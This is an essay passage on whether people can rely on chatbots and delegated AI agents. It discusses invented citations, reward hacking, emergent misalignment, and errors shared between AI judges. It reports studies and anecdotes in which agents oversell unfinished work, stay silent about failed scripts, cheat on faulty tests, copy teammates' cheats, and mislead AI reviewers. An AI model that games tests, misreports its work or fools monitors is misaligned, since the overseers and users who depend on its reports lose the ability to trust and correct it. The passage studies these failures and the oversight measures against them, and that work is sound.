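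The second premise is also open to doubt. Magnus supports it by saying that a chatbot has only a model of discourse. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on records of the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus considers this possible counterexample and replies that a chatbot's representation of a board would be embedded in its model of everything else people say, where irrelevant text could distort it. That would explain why a chatbot makes mistakes, but in replying this way he concedes that learning to predict text can produce something that keeps track of what the text is about. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that a chatbot "cannot possibly" be concerned with truth, at least if "concern" means no more than sensitivity.

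Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, takes a position in between. She says a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. In her view, suitable guardrails can prevent this, so the tendency depends on how a particular model works. Current models guess at very different rates, which fits her view better than the claim that all their output is bullshit. Her view also allows the same model to bullshit in one answer, for example by inventing a reference, and not in the next, where it looks one up.

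"Indifferent to truth" can also mean two things, since it can describe a speaker's aims or the speaker's answers. A student who cares only about her marks is indifferent to truth in her aims, but if the examiner marks accurately, her answers will follow the truth closely. A model whose graders rewarded correct answers could be like her. A reader needs to know whether the model's answers would have been different if the facts had been different, and knowing its aims only partly settles that. Hicks and colleagues say that calling false outputs "bullshit" helps people to predict how these systems behave. The label helps to predict invented references, but it would not have led anyone to expect 49 correct physics calculations out of 50.

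### One answer with a source

On 9 August 2023, Heersmink and colleagues asked two chatbots who was the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. Both correctly answered Marie Curie. ChatGPT gave no source, while Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, cited Wikipedia's list of female Nobel laureates.

To accept all of Bard's answer, a reader has to believe that Curie was the first, that the cited page exists, and that the page supports the claim. A citation can be false even when the answer is true. When asked a day later for an essay with references, both chatbots cited works that do not exist. Bard cited a book by "J. Sutton" and "P. Levy". John Sutton and Neil Levy are real philosophers who write about the essay's topic, but they never wrote a book together.

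| Norm | Before she opens the page | After she finds Curie listed there as the first |
|---|---|---|
| Default entitlement | She may believe the answer unless she has grounds for doubt. If she knows that chatbots invent references, she should at least doubt the citation. | She may believe the page, unless she has grounds to doubt it. |
| Positive evidence | She may believe the answer if she knows that the chatbot does well on common quiz questions. | She may believe it if she has evidence that Wikipedia is reliable about such lists. |
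| Assurance | Nobody has given her their word, unless the company vouches for its answers. | She has at most the word of Wikipedia's editors, most of whom she could not identify. |

Once she has read the page the chatbot helped her find, she is relying on its author's word and no longer needs the chatbot's. A strict defender of the assurance view might send her on to a historian who signs their work, or to the Nobel Foundation, which can vouch for its own records.

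Opening a cited page is most useful when the page does not support the answer. In an invented example, 90 per cent of a chatbot's answers are right. The cited pages support 95 per cent of the right answers and, because pages are sometimes mistaken, 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If the reader finds support, the chance that the answer is right rises from 90 to about 99 per cent. If she finds none, it falls to 33 per cent. She should stop believing the answer until she has looked elsewhere, rather than just assume that the chatbot attached the wrong link.

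## Delegated work: do the grounds for trusting a colleague hold for a model

Checking a finished job can take as long as doing it. Suppose an office manager asks a colleague to match 300 invoices against the bank statements. She reads his report, looks at a few entries and accepts the rest. This is reasonable because of what she knows about him and about people in general. Someone who gives the same job to an agent may be tempted to reason the same way.

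Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said he would consider a colleague "pathologically dishonest" if that colleague oversold his work, played down problems and cheated as often as the models Greenblatt used. He added that the correlations between traits in people don't necessarily apply to AI. This caveat is important because we would expect such a colleague to lie about his expenses and qualifications too, and we would stop believing him about anything.

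Trust between colleagues depends on inferences. People take careful-looking work to be careful, expect someone who is good at one task to be good at similar ones, and treat honesty in small things as a sign of honesty in large ones. They also assume that colleagues stay honest partly for fear of losing their job or reputation, and that a second reviewer will catch what the first missed. These inferences are usually right about people, but the reasons they are right may not apply to a model.

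### Traits that go together

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect that traits which go together in people will also go together in models. A model that learns to continue text by and about people has to learn which traits tend to occur together in a character. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and each training example pushes it towards the sort of person who would behave as the example shows. When researchers trained models to put security holes into code, the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Nothing in the code was about harming people, but someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is more likely than others to be malicious.

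Developers can also separate the two traits, using a technique called *inoculation prompting*. If they rewrite the training requests to ask openly for insecure code, the model learns to write it without becoming malicious, because it is only doing what it was asked. A user who notices a bad habit in a model usually can't tell whether training linked that habit to worse ones or separated them. Grading that rewards reports for looking thorough can also separate traits.

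Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully their account explains what models do. It also fits some correlations between traits better than others. Some traits go together in people because of character, and a model could learn that pattern from text. Others go together because people have limited time and jobs to lose, and a model can learn about those constraints without being subject to them.

### Work that looks careful

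A colleague who hands in a clear, detailed report has probably done the work, because writing such a report takes time and most of the details come from doing the job. The personal blog just a tourist argues more generally that human signs of competence work because they are hard to fake. A language model can produce a detailed report in seconds, whether or not it has done the work.

Suppose, as an invented example, that employees do half of their jobs carefully and write thorough reports on 80 per cent of the careful jobs and 20 per cent of the careless ones. A thorough report then raises the chance that the job was done carefully from 50 to 80 per cent. If a model also does half of its jobs carefully, but writes thorough reports on 95 per cent of the careful jobs and 90 per cent of the careless ones, a thorough report raises that chance only to 51 per cent.

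In Greenblatt's experience, a good-looking report could even be a bad sign. When a model cheated and overstated its results, the run achieved less than an honest one but looked better. When a model left a job unfinished, its report often contained a long list of what it had done, sometimes with check marks.

Managers also take a colleague's silence as good news. If the man with the invoices had lost a page of the bank statements, he would probably tell his manager. Greenblatt had an agent set up some new computers with an existing script. The script produced errors, but the agent reported only that the task was done. When Greenblatt asked about it later, the agent acknowledged that the script had failed. He almost never saw a model report, without being asked, that it might have done something badly.

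Some details in a report are still good evidence. If an agent correctly reports that invoice 214 charges for the same delivery twice, it has almost certainly read that invoice, but this is only weak evidence that it read the other 299.

### From one task to a similar one

If the colleague did well with the invoices, he will probably do well with 300 receipts. People use the same skills for similar tasks, and someone who can do a hard version of a task can nearly always do an easy one.

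Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people apply this reasoning to models. Across 79 tasks, they collected 19,000 examples of people seeing what a model got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' successes did not follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

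A better model might make more mistakes than a weaker one because people rely on it for more. Suppose a weak model does badly in a trial, so the office manager only lets it sort invoices by date, which it does perfectly. A stronger model impresses her with a difficult currency conversion, so she gives it ten kinds of job, and it fails at two that look no harder than the others. It may be better than the weak model at all ten and still make more mistakes.

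Today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but the manager can't predict where the remaining ones will occur. A model's good record with invoices is still good evidence about more invoices of the same kind, at least until the developer changes the model or its settings. Such a change can alter the model's skill overnight, which rarely happens to a bookkeeper's.

### Honesty in small things

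In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, and found that cheating in one situation only weakly predicted cheating in another. Their finding casts some doubt on how employers judge whom to trust. An employer who catches a cashier pocketing small change, for example, is unlikely to give him the key to the safe, because she assumes that both situations test the same character.

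Some evidence supports the inference for models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, summarises a 2025 experiment at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. Anthropic's explanation was that the models had learned from text that cheating and other misconduct go together.

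Anthropic also found that adding a single line to the training instructions, saying that cheating was acceptable, broke this link. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, objects that this does not fix the problem, because it depends on the wording of a prompt. Even if that is right, the result makes it harder to infer serious misconduct from minor cheating, since two models might cheat equally often on coding tests when only one of them would do anything worse.

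The inference can also fail in the other direction. Greenblatt had not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and in an obviously intentional way, but he often found their output on very hard tasks extremely misleading. A manager who tested such a model with simple questions would get honest answers and might trust it too much. Simple answers may be more honest because graders can easily check small, clear statements, which gives training more chances to correct them.

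How long a lapse continues to affect a model also matters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem. In one experiment, some agents could see a teammate's successful cheat while working on their first problem, and others saw no previous work. On a second problem, with no examples to copy, 70 per cent of the first group cheated, compared with 32 per cent of the others.

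But when a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the effect therefore ended with the conversation, whereas a person's bad habits from one job may last for years. A manager who notices an agent cutting corners has good reason to distrust the rest of that session, but less reason to expect the same in the next one. The 32 per cent would still carry over to new sessions, because it comes from the model's weights and instructions, which stay the same.

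### Reputation and punishment

People also behave well because they will still be around when others find out what they did. A colleague who invents results may lose his job, and his next employer may hear why. This reason has little to do with character, so a model is less likely to acquire it from text. A deployed model has no salary to lose, and it normally won't remember a complaint in its next conversation.

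Models can still respond to the prospect of detection within a task, as DeepSeek v4 Pro did when researchers told it that an automatic test was working again. Vaid's experiments tested a situation closer to an office, where people see what happens to colleagues who break the rules. Teams of agents shared a record of one another's submissions, which normally listed code as "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The results below, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

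| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A team record that was still empty | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a notice that an audit had reversed this and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
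| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |

Vaid traced the rise from 7 to 33 per cent to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Seeing a penalty reduced cheating in that experiment from 96 to 68 per cent, but few managers would accept that rate among staff who had just seen a colleague punished for it.

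One explanation is that agents treated acceptance as permission. They often said so in their reasoning, and fewer copied the same cheat when the record did not show it as accepted. A new employee who sees the company approve a forbidden practice might also conclude that nobody takes the rule seriously. Vaid compares the results with research on people's tendency to follow others, which models may well have learned from human text. But the experiments had no human participants, so they don't show whether people would have cheated as often.

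Another explanation is that agents learned from the record how to pass a test that correct code could not pass. This would help explain why most agents copied a cheat even when it had been automatically labelled "rejected". The two explanations could both be true, and neither does much to support the idea that examples of punishment keep models honest.

The findings cover one kind of programming task, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. They also do not apply to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a company's earlier models are a poor guide to how its next one will behave.

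Colleagues also keep one another honest by speaking up. The Next Web reports that in a Google DeepMind experiment, 14% of 100 agents cheated after being told not to. According to tbreak, about 24% acted as whistleblowers, for example by checking suspicious work, warning others or filing complaints. They couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce the rules.

But agents don't always object. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says there is currently no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents that shared a message board tried to report or stop the others. It suggests that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, few of the agents in the group would have objected.

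The company behind a model does have a reputation, but the public may not blame the right company. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), people read about a chatbot or a human assistant that behaved immorally. In the first study, with 720 participants, this lowered their opinion of other chatbots or other human assistants by similar amounts. In the second, the effect persisted for AI but not for humans. If people blame all AI for one system's misconduct, a careless developer suffers only part of the reputational damage it causes, and a careful one gains less from being careful.

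### A second pair of eyes

A second reviewer helps most when she doesn't make the same mistakes as the first and has no stake in the work. People who check each other's accounts often have different training and experience, and each has a reputation to protect. Human reviewers also share blind spots, but models may share many more.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for a panel of nine LLM judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges to which a panel is equivalent:

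effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent judges if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1. The measured correlation was 0.391, so the nine counted as about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

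A more accurate reviewer, or a different kind of reviewer, may still make the same errors as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two kinds of AI judge. It could not establish the cause, and some of the errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters whose scores served as the standard.

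An agent's account of its own work can also mislead AI reviewers. Greenblatt regularly asked separate copies of a model to review what an agent had done. Their reviews were reasonably accurate in straightforward cases, but sometimes an agent convinced them in its write-up that it had achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even when he had told them to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had occurred. They also tended to accept excuses, such as that the missing part was "future work". When agents chose and instructed their own reviewers, the reviews were sometimes much less critical.

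In one case, several agents had worked separately to improve a score, and Greenblatt asked another model to describe their methods and combine them. One of the methods was blatant cheating. The model did not clearly point this out, so he wasted time combining and refining the results. When he asked, it immediately said there had been cheating. It could evidently recognise the problem, but he had originally asked only for a summary. A human colleague would probably have mentioned it anyway.

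Vaid's AI reviewer did much better. It read each submission's code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. A reviewer can therefore catch a clear violation even when it shares a model with the author. Vaid's reviewer may have done better because it applied an explicit rule to short pieces of code, while Greenblatt's had to judge long, open-ended work and often read the author's own account of it. This suggests a norm from human audits, that a review is independent only if the reviewer examines the work itself rather than relying on the author's description.

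### How people trust AI in practice

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews the psychological research. People apply some of their expectations of one another to machines. In one study, participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". People care about a system's apparent morality as well as its performance, and which matters more depends on the system. Performance is more important for a map application, and morality is more important for autonomous weapons.

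People's stated trust can differ from their behaviour. In a study across several cultures, participants said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but both changed their judgements by similar amounts. A manager who says she never trusts the agent may therefore still accept most of its work.

People can trust algorithms too little or too much. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became reluctant to use it, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. It also cites a 2026 study in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident. People seem to lose trust when they notice errors, and a polished report makes errors harder to notice.

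Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured reliance on an AI tool by how much people bid to use it. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by the tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five went wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

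A bidder who expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration, and cared only about average earnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids were lower, and they fell by 6 cents instead of 20. Participants may have doubted their own ability to instruct the tool, which would explain the low bids. Even so, they responded rather weakly to a large difference in the tool's record.

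Bids were only slightly lower after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones, and the difference could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected easy errors to put people off more, and earlier research on simpler algorithms had found such errors especially damaging to trust. When a colleague fails at something easy, we wonder what else he can't do. Perhaps people no longer expect an AI tool to find the same things easy as they do, which would be sensible.

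### Competence and alignment

If the inferences that support trust in a colleague are unreliable for models, people need another basis for deciding when to trust a model. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) propose that trust in an assistant is well placed when the assistant is competent (it can do what it is supposed to do) and aligned with the user's values and interests. On their account, its developers must also be competent to build such an assistant and have the motives and commitments to make it serve its users.

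An assistant can be very competent and still fail the second condition. In their example, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. Testing whether it can book a flight would not reveal this. Similarly, testing whether an agent can match all 300 invoices would not reveal that it tends to stop early and report success.

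The proposal is clear about what trust should depend on, but a user can rarely check alignment for herself. Manzini and colleagues therefore ask for evidence from the assistant's design, the company's practices and outside regulation. They accept that such evidence reduces the need for trust but leaves some uncertainty. They also point out that people who distrust a good assistant and refuse to use it may lose out, and that these may disproportionately be older people or members of groups that earlier technologies have harmed.

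The weak point in the case for trusting a model with delegated work is that it can be aligned in some respects and not in others. An agent may respect its user's privacy and refuse to help criminals, yet still oversell its work. Good behavior in one of these areas is evidence of good behavior in the others only if the traits go together, and it is uncertain whether they do in models.

### The powerful insider

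In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a norm that requires much less confidence in a model. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) advised companies to treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker, though he stressed that models are not necessarily malicious. He concluded that the most trustworthy system will be the one that "enables us to trust the model the least". Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella's principles include that no model should check its own work and that an authorised person should always be able to stop one mid-task.

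Eleven months earlier, Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) had said that successful organisations would treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat". The tone changed noticeably, but the two pieces of advice are partly compatible, because companies also limit what trusted employees can do. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, gives the example of a brilliant analyst who is not authorised to sign for the company's money. How capable someone is and how much authority she should have are separate questions, but many companies currently answer both at once when they switch on an agent.

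The comparison with an insider also has limits. A bank restricts its employees' access, but it also interviews them, checks their references and relies on their wish to keep their jobs. These ordinary grounds for trust are weak or missing with a model, so access restrictions matter more.

Nadella's norm is also better at limiting damage than at ensuring good work. An agent that can read invoices but not make payments will not empty the company's account, but it can still report that it matched 300 invoices when it matched 40. The manager needs another norm for deciding whether to believe that report.

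### Who answers for the work

Nadella also wrote that companies "can't outsource responsibility" for what AI does on their behalf, whatever assurances a model provider gives. A court applied the same principle when it fined the two lawyers who had relied on cases ChatGPT invented. The norm makes practical sense because whoever deploys a model chooses the job, knows what depends on it and can decide how much to check, and because the model can't compensate anyone.

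The norm that people are answerable for work they do with AI may be hard to live by, however. Everett and colleagues describe a simulated drone strike in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when AI helped them. In another experiment, people were more likely to cheat in a dice game when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. Using AI may therefore weaken people's sense of responsibility, which is a reason to state the norm plainly before the work begins.

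Making the deployer answerable could also leave developers with too little responsibility. The office manager cannot inspect how a developer trained the model, and only the developer can correct a tendency to oversell. With the conditions that Manzini and colleagues place on developers, she can answer to her employer for the invoices while the developer answers to her for what it told her about the model.

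She has to answer for the work, but how much of it she should check depends on the error rate and on what checking and missed errors cost. Suppose checking an invoice costs $1 of her time and a missed error costs the company $50. Checking is worthwhile if more than 2 per cent of the invoices contain an error. She may reasonably assume a lower rate for a colleague with a good reputation and a careful manner.

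For a model, she has to find out the error rate by checking. If she checks *n* randomly chosen invoices and finds no errors, she can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. To bring that limit down to 2 per cent, she needs to check 150 invoices, half the job, and find no errors. The next batch of similar invoices would need much less checking, as long as nobody had changed the model or its settings.
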